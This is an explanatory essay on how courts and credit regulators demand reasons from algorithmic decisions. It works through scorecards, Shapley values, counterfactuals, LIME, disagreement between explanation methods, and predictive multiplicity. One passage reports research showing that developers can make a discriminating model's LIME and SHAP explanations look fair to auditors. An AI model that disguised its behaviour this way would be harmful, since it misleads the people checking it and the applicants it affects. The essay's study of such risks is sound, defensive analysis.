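Colombia's Constitutional Court dealt with a similar claim in ruling T-323 of 2024, an early decision on generative AI. A judge in Cartagena had asked ChatGPT questions and copied its answers into a judgment about an autistic boy's medical fees. The court found no breach of due process because the judge had already reached his decision and worked out his reasons before he consulted ChatGPT. It warned that AI must not replace a judge's own reasoning, and called for guidelines and disclosure. This resembles the concern in *Tickner*, but the test is hard to apply if nobody can tell whether the judge's reasons came before the AI's text.

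Judges demanded a specific explanation in words when people needed one to respond to a factual claim, such as the claim that a man in Idaho could now dress himself. They looked for more than an explanation when the tool itself was in doubt, because an explanation could not fix Idaho's data or show a Houston teacher that SAS had calculated a score correctly.

None of these courts had to decide what to do about a machine-learning model that nobody can follow even with full access. Chesterman, like Selbst and Barocas, treats secrecy and technical complexity as older problems that judges can handle by ordering disclosure or calling an expert (*AI's "Black Box" Problem*). The obstacles in Wisconsin and Houston were mainly commercial secrets, and Idaho's tool was a list of additions and subtractions. The French ruling comes closest to dealing with an inscrutable model, but the Conseil reviewed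 a statute rather than a working system.

The cases are also weak evidence of how often officials use tools they cannot explain. People rarely sue over a tool they don't know about, and few can afford to. The Idaho claimants' lawyers had earned more than $400,000 in fees by 2016, and a union with over 6,100 members brought the Houston case. Strong claims may also settle before a judge rules. The judgments are better evidence of which arguments persuade judges, though only on the facts of each case and under the law of each country.

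### Have judges written a common law of explanation?

In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professor Ashley Deeks predicted that judges would develop standards case by case, creating a "common law of xAI" (explainable AI). They would ask for different explanations for different audiences, and developers would build tools to provide them. She expected agencies to demand such tools before anyone sued. She also thought that sentencing judges had good reasons to ask for explanations, such as their duty to give reasons and the risk that a higher court would overturn the sentence.

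Deeks's prediction has come partly true. The standards vary with what people need, although the main rulings from Wisconsin, Idaho and Houston came before her essay. Italy's Council of State built on its earlier ruling within eight months, much as she described, even though Italy is not a common-law country. But the broadest right to an explanation, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, came from judges interpreting legislation.

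Developers and agencies have not clearly responded as she hoped. The publisher of Idaho's new assessment left the state rather than release its manual. The agency, already in court over secrecy, had not asked about the manual in advance. In Wisconsin, *Loomis* had already reduced the pressure on sentencing judges, who can satisfy an appeal court by heeding the warnings and citing other factors. Judges in these cases asked for notices, manuals, data and records, but none ordered officials to use a technical method that extracts reasons from a model.

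## How are reasons drawn from a statistical model?

A lender that must give a refused applicant specific reasons has to derive them from its model. Regulation B does not prescribe a method, so two careful lenders with the same model could send the same applicant different main reasons without either making a calculation error.

The loan applicant differs from a typical applicant in her high debts, her missed payment and her short time in her job. The lender can enter a typical applicant's data into its tool, change these features separately or together, and note the scores.

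| What differs from a typical applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 |
| High debts | 60 |
| Missed payment | 55 |
| Short time in job | 68 |
| High debts and missed payment | 35 |
| High debts and short time in job | 58 |
| Missed payment and short time in job | 53 |
| All three (the refused applicant) | 33 |

The pass mark is 50. Taken separately, the applicant's debts lower her score by 10 points, her missed payment by 15 and her short time in the job by 2, which makes 27. But she scored 37 points less than the typical applicant. The other 10 points come from an interaction, because the tool deducts more for high debts when the applicant has also missed a payment. Those 10 points could be attributed to either the debts or the missed payment, so anyone who wants to rank the reasons for her score needs a rule for dividing the points between the two.

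### Reading reasons off a scorecard

The simplest solution is to use a model with no interactions between features. A scorecard, for example, awards points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up, so each fact affects the total separately.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe how lenders conventionally set the points. An analyst sorts past borrowers into categories, such as those with and without a recent missed payment, and calculates a "weight of evidence" for each category:

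weight of evidence = log (share of defaulters in the category ÷ share of non-defaulters in the category)

If 30 per cent of defaulters but only 10 per cent of borrowers who repaid had missed a payment, the weight of evidence for a missed payment is log 3, or about 1.1. A positive value indicates a higher risk of default, and a negative value a lower risk. A regression then multiplies each value by a coefficient that takes the other features into account, and the lender converts the results into points.

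Suppose the lender replaced its tool with a scorecard that applied only the three separate penalties. The applicant would score 43 instead of 33, because the scorecard leaves out the interaction, and she would still fail. The lender could then compare her points with other people's:

| Feature | Refused applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants just above the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
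| Debts | 15 | 25 | 23 |
| Payment record | 15 | 30 | 18 |
| Time in job | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 43 | 70 | 55 |

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, describes two ways to select reasons. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. It may also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to either of these.

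Compared with all applicants, she lost 15 points on her payment record, 10 on her debts and 2 on her time in the job, so her main reason is the missed payment. Compared with people who only just passed, she lost 3 points on her payment record, 8 on her debts and 1 on her time in the job, so her main reason is her debts. She loses fewer points on her payment record in the second comparison because, in this example, many of the people who only just pass have missed payments too. The lender has to choose a comparison even though everyone can see exactly how the scorecard works, and the commentary does not require the lender to tell her which one it chose.

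*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the US bank Wells Fargo, criticises models that sort people into categories. Such a model can give very different scores to two almost identical applicants on either side of a boundary, and the lender cannot sensibly explain the difference. The paper argues that scores should change smoothly and that each feature should push the score in the direction credit experts expect, so that another missed payment never improves an applicant's score.

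An additive model can meet both conditions. It uses a curve instead of a table of points for each feature, and adds up the results:

score = g₁(debts) + g₂(payment record) + g₃(time in job)

The contribution of her debts is the first curve's value at her level of debt minus its value at the debt level of the person the lender compares her with. The contribution therefore depends on her data as well as on the model. If both people owe the same amount, debts contribute nothing to the difference between them, however much the model relies on debts in general.

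Researchers have used modern methods to fit simple models, including one described by Bibal and colleagues that uses only a few features and gives them whole-number weights. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that an Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of additive model, with only ten features performed about as well as a black box on data from the lending platform Lending Club. This result comes from one dataset, and the loss of accuracy may be greater on others.

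Some additive models also include a few interactions between pairs of features. Such a model could reproduce the loan tool exactly. It would start at 70 and subtract 10 for high debts, 15 for a missed payment, 2 for a short time in the job, and another 10 for having both high debts and a missed payment. A person could follow the whole calculation, but the lender would again need a rule for those last 10 points.

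### Sharing out the lost points

The best-known rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how cooperating players could divide their joint gains. Applied to the loan tool, his rule divides the 37 lost points among three features.

The lender starts with the typical applicant and changes one feature at a time until it reaches the refused applicant. The loss at each step depends on the order. Her debts cost 10 points if the lender changes them first, but 20 if it changes them after the missed payment. The Shapley value of a feature is its average cost over all possible orders:

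φ(k) = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with k) − v(S) ]

Here k is the feature in question and n is the number of features. S is a set of other features that the lender has already changed, s is the number of features in that set, and v(S) is the resulting score. The sum runs over every possible S. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly those features come before k. For her debts, the calculation is:

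| Already changed | Score before and after adding her debts | Change | Weight | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 to 60 | −10 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| Missed payment | 55 to 35 | −20 | 1/6 | −3.33 |
| Time in job | 68 to 58 | −10 | 1/6 | −1.67 |
| Both | 53 to 33 | −20 | 1/3 | −6.67 |
| Total | | | | −15 |

For the missed payment, the four changes are −15, −25, −15 and −25, and their average with the same weights is −20. Time in the job subtracts 2 points in every order, so its value is −2. The three values add up to −37, the full difference between 70 and 33. The rule splits the extra 10 points equally between the two interacting features.

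Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, but equal sharing is still a convention. The tool does not divide those 10 points, so a lender that reports "debts, −15" is partly describing the rule it chose.

The lender also has to choose a reference to compare the applicant with. Nair and colleagues adapted an existing version of the method, Baseline Shapley, so that a lender can compare a refused applicant with any single record it would accept. They report that lenders commonly use a reference with the best or nearly the best values, and suggest that a median might be more reasonable.

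Suppose the lender instead picks someone who only just passed. This person scored 55, and also missed a payment, but is typical in every other way. Changing the reference person's debts to match the refused applicant's now always costs 20 points, because the missed payment is there from the start. The new Shapley values are:

| Feature | Compared with the typical applicant (70) | Compared with the applicant who just passed (55) |
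|---|---|---|
| Debts | −15 | −20 |
| Missed payment | −20 | 0 |
| Time in job | −2 | −2 |
| Total | −37 | −22 |

The missed payment is the main reason when the applicant is compared with a typical applicant, but it is not a reason when she is compared with someone who got the loan with a similar payment record. Both columns are correct, and the tool and her data are the same in both.

The second column would be a risky basis for an adverse action notice. Without the missed payment, she would have passed with 58 points, so a letter that left it out would probably break Regulation B's rule against omitting a principal reason. Averaging over many people who just passed, as the commentary suggests, makes that omission less likely, because some of them will have clean payment records.

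Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of reference matters by simulating credit records in which they knew the true risk of default. In each of five runs, they compared 400 refused applicants first with a random group of people who had only just passed, and then with those whom the model treated as most similar to each applicant. This switch changed the main reason for refusal in 32 per cent of cases. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula for risk changed it in about 7 per cent. In this simulation, the choice of reference mattered far more than the model's errors. The 32 per cent figure may not hold for real lenders, whose data and comparison groups will differ.

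One simulated applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53 per cent of her available credit. When she was compared with the random group, the overdue account was easily the main reason, and her use of credit slightly favoured her. Everyone in the more similar group also had overdue accounts, but they used only 27 per cent of their credit on average, so her use of credit became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

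Overlapping features cause another difficulty. Nair and colleagues simulated a credit card lender whose model had one feature for all credit enquiries in the past 12 months and another for card enquiries in the past 24 months. For one refused applicant, the first feature accounted for 31 per cent of the difference from the reference and the second for 6 per cent. Treated as a single factor, enquiries accounted for 36 per cent. A lender that leaves such features separate may rank a real reason lower because its contribution is divided between them.

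Some features also have to change together. The share of available credit that a borrower uses is her balance divided by her limit, so changing one of these figures alone creates an impossible record. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore treat the three as a group. The lender can then tell that the group lowered her score, but not whether to give the reason as a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of credit.

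A Shapley value also doesn't measure whether a feature is good evidence of default. High debts, missed payments and frequent credit enquiries are often signs of the same financial trouble. If a lender already knows about the missed payments and enquiries, the debts may add little evidence, even if the model takes many points off for them. Sudjianto and Burakov measure this separately, by comparing the odds of default with and without the information about debts. If that information raises the chance of default from 10 to 20 per cent, the odds increase by a factor of 2.25. A lender would need this kind of evidence to justify counting debts against an applicant.

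The amount of computation required also limits the method. Three features require eight runs of the tool for each reference, and twenty require more than a million. Nair and colleagues consider twenty features manageable and suggest combining related features when there are more.

### Finding a change that would reverse the decision

Counterfactual explanations avoid dividing up the lost points. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that a person can use such an explanation without understanding the model.

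The table of scores contains three possible answers for the loan applicant. She would have scored 53 with typical debts and 58 without the missed payment, so either change would have got her the loan. She would have scored only 35 with a typical time in her job.

A real tool may have hundreds of features that can take many values, so the lender needs a way to search for the smallest sufficient change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell use this formula:

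min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The applicant's data is x, and x′ is an altered version of it. The tool scores x′ as f(x′), and the target score y′ is 50. The first term penalizes missing the target, and the second, d, measures how far the altered data is from hers. The computer searches for the x′ with the lowest total, then repeats the search with a larger λ, which increases this penalty, until the score is close enough to 50. Starting the search from different random points can produce several counterfactuals.

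The search can also find partial changes. Suppose she owes £10,000 more than a typical applicant, and her score rises steadily as she repays it. Repaying the full £10,000 would add 20 points, but she needs only 17, so repaying £8,500 would be enough.

To decide which change is smallest, the lender has to compare pounds of debt with missed payments. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest dividing each change by a measure of how much applicants normally differ on that feature:

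d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To find it for debts, the lender takes the median debt, works out how far each applicant's debt is from it, and takes the median of those distances. If the MAD is £4,000, repaying £8,500 counts as a change of about 2.1 units. Adding up absolute differences tends to favour changing a few features over changing many slightly, which makes the result easier to explain.

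The measure fails for missed payments if more than half of applicants have none, because the median absolute deviation is then zero and the formula divides by it. The lender then has to choose a scale. Removing a missed payment is the closest counterfactual if the lender counts it as 1 unit, but repaying debt is closer if the lender counts it as 3. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue more generally in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that data on past applicants cannot by itself put different features on a common scale.

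The search may also find an impossible record, such as one with lower total debt but the same balance on every account. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell point out that nearly the same mathematics produces the tiny changes to a photograph that make image-recognition software mislabel it. They therefore want the altered record to describe a person who could exist, as well as one similar to the original.

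Counterfactuals can sometimes expose discrimination. The three researchers trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some counterfactuals for Black students changed the student's race, which showed that the model's predictions for those students depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no effect.

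### Why the main reason may be poor advice

When the applicant is compared with a typical one, her missed payment is the main reason for the refusal, at −20, but she cannot undo it. Her debts come second, at −15, and repaying them would be enough to get her the loan.

She could not work this out from the Shapley values. If she added the 15 points for her debts back to her score of 33, she would get 48 and conclude that repaying them would not be enough. But repaying them would raise her score to 53, because it would remove the whole interaction, not just the half that the rule assigned to debts. Shapley values divide up the difference between two people's scores, and do not predict what will happen if one of them changes a single feature.

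A counterfactual gives her that prediction, but she still has to work out how to act on it. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who is told by a lender to earn more. He could move to a better-paid job, but that would reset his time in his current job, which the lender also counts. If he stayed and waited for a pay rise, his income and time in the job would both increase, and he might need a smaller rise than the lender had said.

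Time could help the loan applicant in the same way. Suppose the tool ignores missed payments after six months, and by then her time in the job no longer counts as short. She would score 60 without repaying any of her extra debt. She could not learn this from any of the counterfactuals that change one feature. If she needs the money now, she should repay what she can, but if she can wait, she may not have to do anything.

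To choose the best advice for an applicant, the lender would have to know how soon she needs the loan, whether she has savings and how secure her job is. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her privacy and decide what is good for her to respect her autonomy. The lender could offer several counterfactuals and let her choose, but each one would reveal a little more about a model it may want to keep secret.

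They also see a case for giving principal reasons, because a lender that tells a rejected applicant only how to pass next time may never mention the factors that counted most against her.

### Imitating the model near one applicant

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one for cases similar to a particular person's. The best-known method for building one is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It creates many altered copies of the person's record, runs the tool on each, and fits a linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies that are more similar to the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as reasons.

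For people very similar to the loan applicant, removing the high debts adds 20 points, removing the missed payment adds 25, and lengthening the time in the job adds 2. A surrogate that matched each of these changes would predict a score of 80 for someone with none of the three problems, but the tool gives that person 70. The surrogate's prediction is 10 points too high because it counts the interaction twice.

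Nair and colleagues reject LIME for explaining refusals when the applicant and the reference are far apart, because a linear model may then fit badly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell add that anyone building a surrogate model must trade off its accuracy, simplicity and the range of cases it covers. They found that different choices could produce widely different estimates of a feature's importance, which would matter in a dispute.

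### From number to sentence

All of these methods produce numbers or altered data, but the lender still has to write a letter. To automate this, the lender can prepare a list of reason codes, each linking a feature or group of features to a stock phrase. For each refusal, software ranks the features and inserts the phrases for the top few into the letter.

A letter to the loan applicant might list the values −20, −15 and −2 as "recent missed payment", "total debts" and "length of employment". It would not show that the third reason accounts for only 2 of the 37 lost points. If she reads the three reasons as equal, she might decide to stay in her job for another year and reapply, but that alone would raise her score only to 35.

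The lender could leave out the third reason. Regulation B requires it to disclose every principal reason, but as Barocas and colleagues point out, neither the regulation nor the statutes clearly define "principal". The commentary sets no fixed number and says only that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Four are enough for a refusal with two large causes, but if a model has taken a point or two off her score for each of thirty features, a letter listing four would leave out most of the explanation.

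The phrase may also omit whether a value was too high or too low. According to the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Applicants would usually guess the direction correctly, but they could be wrong under the points system that Winnie Taylor described, in which newcomers to an address got more points than people who had been there for a year. An applicant who responded to "length of residence" by staying at the same address could have lowered her score.

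Stock phrases for single features also leave out interactions between features. The lender could tell the loan applicant, "Your debts counted twice as heavily because you had recently missed a payment." This simple, truthful explanation would help her understand why another customer with the same debts got a loan. But the lender would have to write such a phrase in advance for each combination that matters, or have a language model write it, which could introduce further errors.

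US law lets lenders go beyond stock phrases. The sample form in Regulation B, as published by CustomsMobile, lets a lender add a factor missing from the list, or tick "other" and explain. A lender could also include the amounts, the comparison group and a counterfactual. The methods could support much more detail than the law requires.

The wording of an explanation also affects whether it is faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that notices can discourage discrimination only if they state the real grounds for a decision, because otherwise a lender could rely on a protected characteristic and give a harmless reason instead. A lender might calculate the contributions correctly and still mislead people through its list of codes, for example if the code for a short time in a job read "insufficient income". Anyone checking the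 notices therefore needs to see that list as well as the model.

### What lenders and public bodies use now

*Navigating Disagreement* reports that US lenders have long used scorecards and have recently begun to use more complex machine learning as well. In slides on bank supervision, Francesco Cometa associates scorecards and similar regression models with traditional banks, and machine learning with newer online lenders, which often rely on post-hoc explanations.

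That division is becoming less clear in Europe. In 2025 the European Central Bank held workshops with 13 banks that used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that for credit scoring these banks mainly used models built from decision trees. A small tree is easy to read, but modern methods often combine hundreds. Most of the banks used explainability tools to monitor their models. None let a model keep learning after deployment, so a bank can at least rerun the same model when a customer complains.

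The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that six banks described their credit-scoring systems as fully explainable and three as partially explainable. The banks mentioned expert reviews and tools that measure how much each input contributes to the output, as Shapley values do, although the ECB does not name the methods. The banks had no shared understanding of what "explainable" meant. Some could state the factors behind an output but not the detailed decision process. In some cases, the "human in the loop" only explained the decision to customers who asked. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample.

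Germany's largest change has been in the opposite direction, towards a scorecard. SCHUFA, the credit agency whose scores led to the EU ruling of 2023, introduced a new score on 17 March 2026. The score uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 data points, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. SCHUFA says each criterion earns points, which people can easily add up to get a total on a scale from 100 to 999. PwC Legal reports that someone with no payment defaults or similar problems gets 264 points for that criterion. About a quarter of the companies that bought SCHUFA's older industry scores have switched, and SCHUFA expects around half of its customers to use the new score by the end of 2026. Many German lenders and shops therefore still use scores that their customers cannot add up.

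Even the new score has confused some people. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, collected complaints from people whose rating had fallen although their finances and payment behaviour had not changed. One person could not identify any reason why their rating had dropped to "good". The points show how SCHUFA calculated the new score, but these people wanted to know why it was worse than the old one. To answer them, SCHUFA would have to compare the new scorecard with the old model, which was not a scorecard.

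There is much less evidence about the methods that public bodies use. The tools in the best-known court cases were often fixed rules or sums, such as Idaho's disability budgets, so officials could have read the reasons directly from them. The law sometimes gives public bodies a reason to use such tools. Bibal and colleagues distinguish legal duties to disclose the main features, all the features, the way features combine in a decision, or the whole model. A French authority that uses a scorecard can meet its duty to disclose weights and operations by listing the points. If it used a black box, it could offer Shapley values, but these depend on a reference person whom the French rule does not mention, and they do not describe the model's operations.

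## Do those reasons hold up in a dispute?

A lender that refuses a loan also writes the explanation, and the applicant may later use that explanation against the lender in a complaint or lawsuit. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls such a situation adversarial and contrasts it with cooperative ones, such as a company working with doctors who use its software to detect skin cancer. The company and the doctors both want explanations that expose the software's faults, whereas a lender gains more from an explanation that nobody can contest. The lender can produce one without lying, because explanation methods give several defensible answers for the same decision.

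### How much choice the deployer has

Bordt and colleagues tried the usual explanation methods on public datasets, one of which describes 1,000 loan applicants in Germany by 20 features. For an ordinary black-box model, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant and no principled way to choose among them.

To shorten such a list, a lender has to assume which facts a person can change. It may set its software to leave out age and race, which is sensible because applicants can't change them. But Barocas and colleagues point out that if a decision depended largely on such a fact, the counterfactual may hide it and persuade the applicant that the outcome was under her control. The lender also has to decide which loan its advice is for. Advice on how to qualify for a loan with a high interest rate is of little use to an applicant who would accept only a low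 one, but the lender may profit from giving it.

Methods that rank features leave just as much room to choose an explanation. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one model's prediction about one person's income. One method gave heavy weight to the first of 12 features, while another gave the most weight to the ninth. The choice of comparison group also affected the result. In an invented example with two groups of people, comparing someone only with her own group, instead of with everyone, moved almost all the weight from one feature to another. A lender could change the comparison group in the same way in a discrimination case, where the dispute is about the difference between groups.

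Bordt and colleagues accept that these methods ought to give different results, because they measure different properties of a model. They argue that laws requiring reasons rarely specify which property counts, so the deployer decides.

People who work with these methods often run into this problem. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

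The team then compared six methods on four datasets. One model was a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the features that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger in the German credit data, which have more features. But the banks in the European Central Bank's workshops mainly used models built from decision trees for credit scoring, and four of the six methods do not work on such models. A bank may therefore have fewer methods to choose from than the six in the study.

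Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study in which 25 people compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. About a third of their answers favoured a method because of its theory or publication date, and another third favoured the explanation that better matched the participant's intuition. Of the fourteen participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven followed a personal rule, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more accurate. The sample is small, but the reliance on intuition is a concern because the explanation that seems most natural may also look the most harmless.

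Measuring an explanation's accuracy would settle the matter only if people agreed on how to measure it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* shows that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test checks whether the model still supports the same output when only the stated reasons are kept, while another checks whether that support falls when they are removed.

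Suppose an applicant has a past bankruptcy and no income, and the lender would refuse her for either. A letter that mentions only the bankruptcy passes the test that keeps the stated reason, because the bankruptcy is enough for a refusal, but fails the test that removes it, because the lender would still refuse her for having no income. The paper concludes that someone has to choose the test according to what the explanation is for. It applies this to a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons, and finds that the rules and purposes of adverse action notices justify some of the procedure's choices but leave others open.

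Besides choosing a convenient explanation method, a dishonest developer can make a biased model's explanations look fair. In 2020 the computer scientist Dylan Slack and colleagues showed this for LIME and for SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), both methods consistently produced fair-looking explanations in that setting while the deployed model discriminated. The survey also covers later work showing that this deception is possible even when outsiders can see the model's predictions, if an auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. These results show that a developer could do this, but they are not evidence that lenders do.

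### Equally accurate models, different answers

The lender's tool gave the loan applicant a score of 33 using a model that someone had chosen over others that might have predicted default just as well. Equally accurate models can give the same person different outcomes, which is called predictive multiplicity.

Suppose two models each make correct predictions for 90 out of 100 past borrowers. If they make the same ten mistakes, their predictions match for everyone. If they make entirely different mistakes, their predictions differ for 20 people, and the outcome for each of them depends on which model the lender picked. The loan applicant could be in the same position. Another model might give less weight to a single missed payment and more to something else, and give her a score of 52.

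Models can also produce the same decision but different risk estimates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes two models that make the same yes-or-no predictions, but one estimates a particular person's risk at 9.3 per cent and the other at 40 per cent. A lender that based its interest rates on risk would charge that person very different amounts depending on which model it used.

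Two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) shows this with two models that rely on different features. Bordt and colleagues found another example in diabetes data, where a linear model and a model made of many decision trees agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model.

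Their test on the German credit data is closer to a loan dispute. They generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant using one model, and fewer than half also worked for a second model. An applicant might therefore follow a lender's advice exactly and find that it no longer works because the lender has switched to an equally good model.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls it "decision-basis multiplicity" when models reach the same decision on different grounds. It also cautions that differing explanations do not conclusively prove that two models work differently, which is sensible given how much explanation methods disagree about a single model.

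It is unclear how many real decisions multiplicity affects. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the number of good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, so the problem may be much milder than worst-case calculations suggest. Disagreement about 20 borrowers in 100 is such a worst case. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that, for medical predictions, more flexible models disagree less when their flexibility also makes them more accurate, so simpler models may not solve every problem in this area. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that researchers have generally not tested whether differences between models change what human decision-makers do.

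*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that people can contest a decision on the ground of multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about them. If the deployer has no good reason to prefer the model it used, there is at least some chance that the decision is open to challenge. The paper considers ordinary explanations weaker evidence, because an explanation that clashes with common sense shows that there is an error somewhere, but that is not enough to overturn the decision.

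An applicant would find this argument hard to use in court. The GDPR entitles her to an explanation of the procedure the lender applied, not of the models it rejected, and she lacks the data to build a rival model. The argument would have suited the effects test that the CFPB removed from its US credit rules in 2026, because an equally accurate model that refused fewer women would have been strong evidence against the lender.

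Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Multiplicity* that a deployer can also choose, from among equally accurate models, one that serves its own interests. They found that inspectors can reliably catch this only if the deployer registered in advance how it would choose a model.

### A reason or a rationalisation?

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that an approximate reason is no better than none. They imagine a court clerk who has to tell a prisoner why a judge refused him parole. The clerk doesn't know, so he looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that this was the reason. His statement fits the facts, but others might fit equally well, perhaps even that everyone who got parole was wearing a blue T-shirt. Babic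 and Cohen call the clerk's answer a rationalisation and argue that post-hoc methods produce the same thing.

Their main example is an invented law school that uses a neural network to admit students by entrance test score and college grades. On a chart of these two features, the boundary between admission and rejection is a curve. The school explains the curve with a straight line, which fits well for average applicants. But the line puts the required grade average for an applicant with a test score of 175 at only about 3.0, when she needs at least 3.4. The school could draw a different line for her, but that line would be wrong about other people. Two rejected applicants who compared their explanations might find that the school had given them different rules, neither of which it had used. Such explanations are not reasons in Schauer's sense, because the school would not apply them to the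 next similar case.

This criticism is strongest against local surrogates such as LIME, which describe a simpler model in place of the real one. It is weaker against methods that only run the real model. A lender can change one fact and run its tool again, whereas the clerk never found out what the judge would have decided if the prisoner had had a diploma. If the lender tells the loan applicant that she would have scored 58 without the missed payment, it is reporting a fact about the tool. Babic and Cohen extend their criticism to SHAP, but a lender can also compute exact Shapley values from the tool's real outputs and a convention for dividing up the lost points. Giving two applicants different accounts of the same feature is not necessarily insincere either, because the loan tool counts high debts twice as heavily after a missed payment.

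Selection is still a problem. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that a correct explanation may not be the only one possible, and that a company can mislead people by leaving out a factor such as gender. A lender that runs five explanation methods and sends the applicant the most respectable answer behaves much like the clerk, even if every answer is true.

*Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) argues that the legal practice of giving reasons assumes a human decision-maker. A judge who expects criticism may decide more carefully, but a model does not consider the consequences of its predictions. The paper concludes that automated explanations mainly strengthen the system's authority and could lead people to trust it without good grounds. Although a model cannot expect criticism, the people who build and use it can, which is why Strandburg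 wants them to explain their design choices.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield is more accepting of reasons that did not cause the decision. She argues that people need a justification that follows the rules of their community. On this view, a bank that doesn't know why its model refused someone may cite any legitimate ground that fits the data, such as a low credit score.

Babic and Cohen reply with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences because of racism but always cites their lack of remorse. Each explanation would be acceptable by itself, but the judge never applies the same standard to white defendants. They add that people cannot plan around a reason that played no part in the decision. Like Slosser and Olsen's view, Hadfield's might suit a court that asks only whether an official's decision is legally sound. But it does not help a lender, because both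 Regulation B and the GDPR require explanations that match what the lender actually did.

### Making the reasons harder to manipulate

Defenders of post-hoc methods can also point out that people reconstruct their own reasons. Babic and Cohen agree that judges often cannot identify what moved them, and think the law tolerates this because it cannot require the impossible. But a lender can choose a model whose calculation anyone can read, so the law can require more of the lender. The comparison with judges is therefore a good reason not to insist on perfect explanations, but it does not excuse a deployer from using the best explanation available.

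Interpretable models meet most of Babic and Cohen's objection, because the lender can describe the calculation it actually used. Multiplicity may even make such models easier to find. Babic and Cohen cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that when many models perform equally well, at least one is likely to be interpretable. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with only three rules predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case. Babic and Cohen would make interpretable models the default but allow an opaque one where there is evidence that it is more suitable. They would consider stricter rules for criminal justice and for allocating donated organs.

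But even with an interpretable model such as a scorecard, the main reason for a decision depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The lender could also choose between several equally accurate scorecards. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial conditions.

A regulator could remove much of this freedom by making lenders fix their method and reference group in advance. The commentary on Regulation B currently lets lenders choose between reference groups. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses the term "explanation specification" for the whole procedure that produces a counterfactual, including the model and data, the method of generating counterfactuals and the criterion for ranking them. A lender that had to register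 this specification could not wait for a complaint and then pick the most convenient explanation. Barocas and colleagues asked for less in 2019, proposing as an absolute minimum that deployers disclose their method.

A fixed method may still be the wrong one, and a lender could choose one that generally makes its decisions look good. But even if the method is arbitrary, the lender must apply it to every applicant, and consumer groups can criticise it before anyone's case depends on it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell would go further for counterfactual explanations and treat them as promises, so an applicant who made the stated change would get the loan even if the lender had since replaced its model. The lender might then have to make some loans that its current model would reject.

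Someone independent has to run the tool to check that the lender has told the truth, because neither interpretability nor a fixed method guarantees it. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can do this should ignore the lender's explanations and test the tool's decisions directly, for instance by comparing results for men and women on data she chooses. Direct testing is the best way to detect models that only appear fair, and in the EU a lender cannot block it simply by claiming a trade secret.

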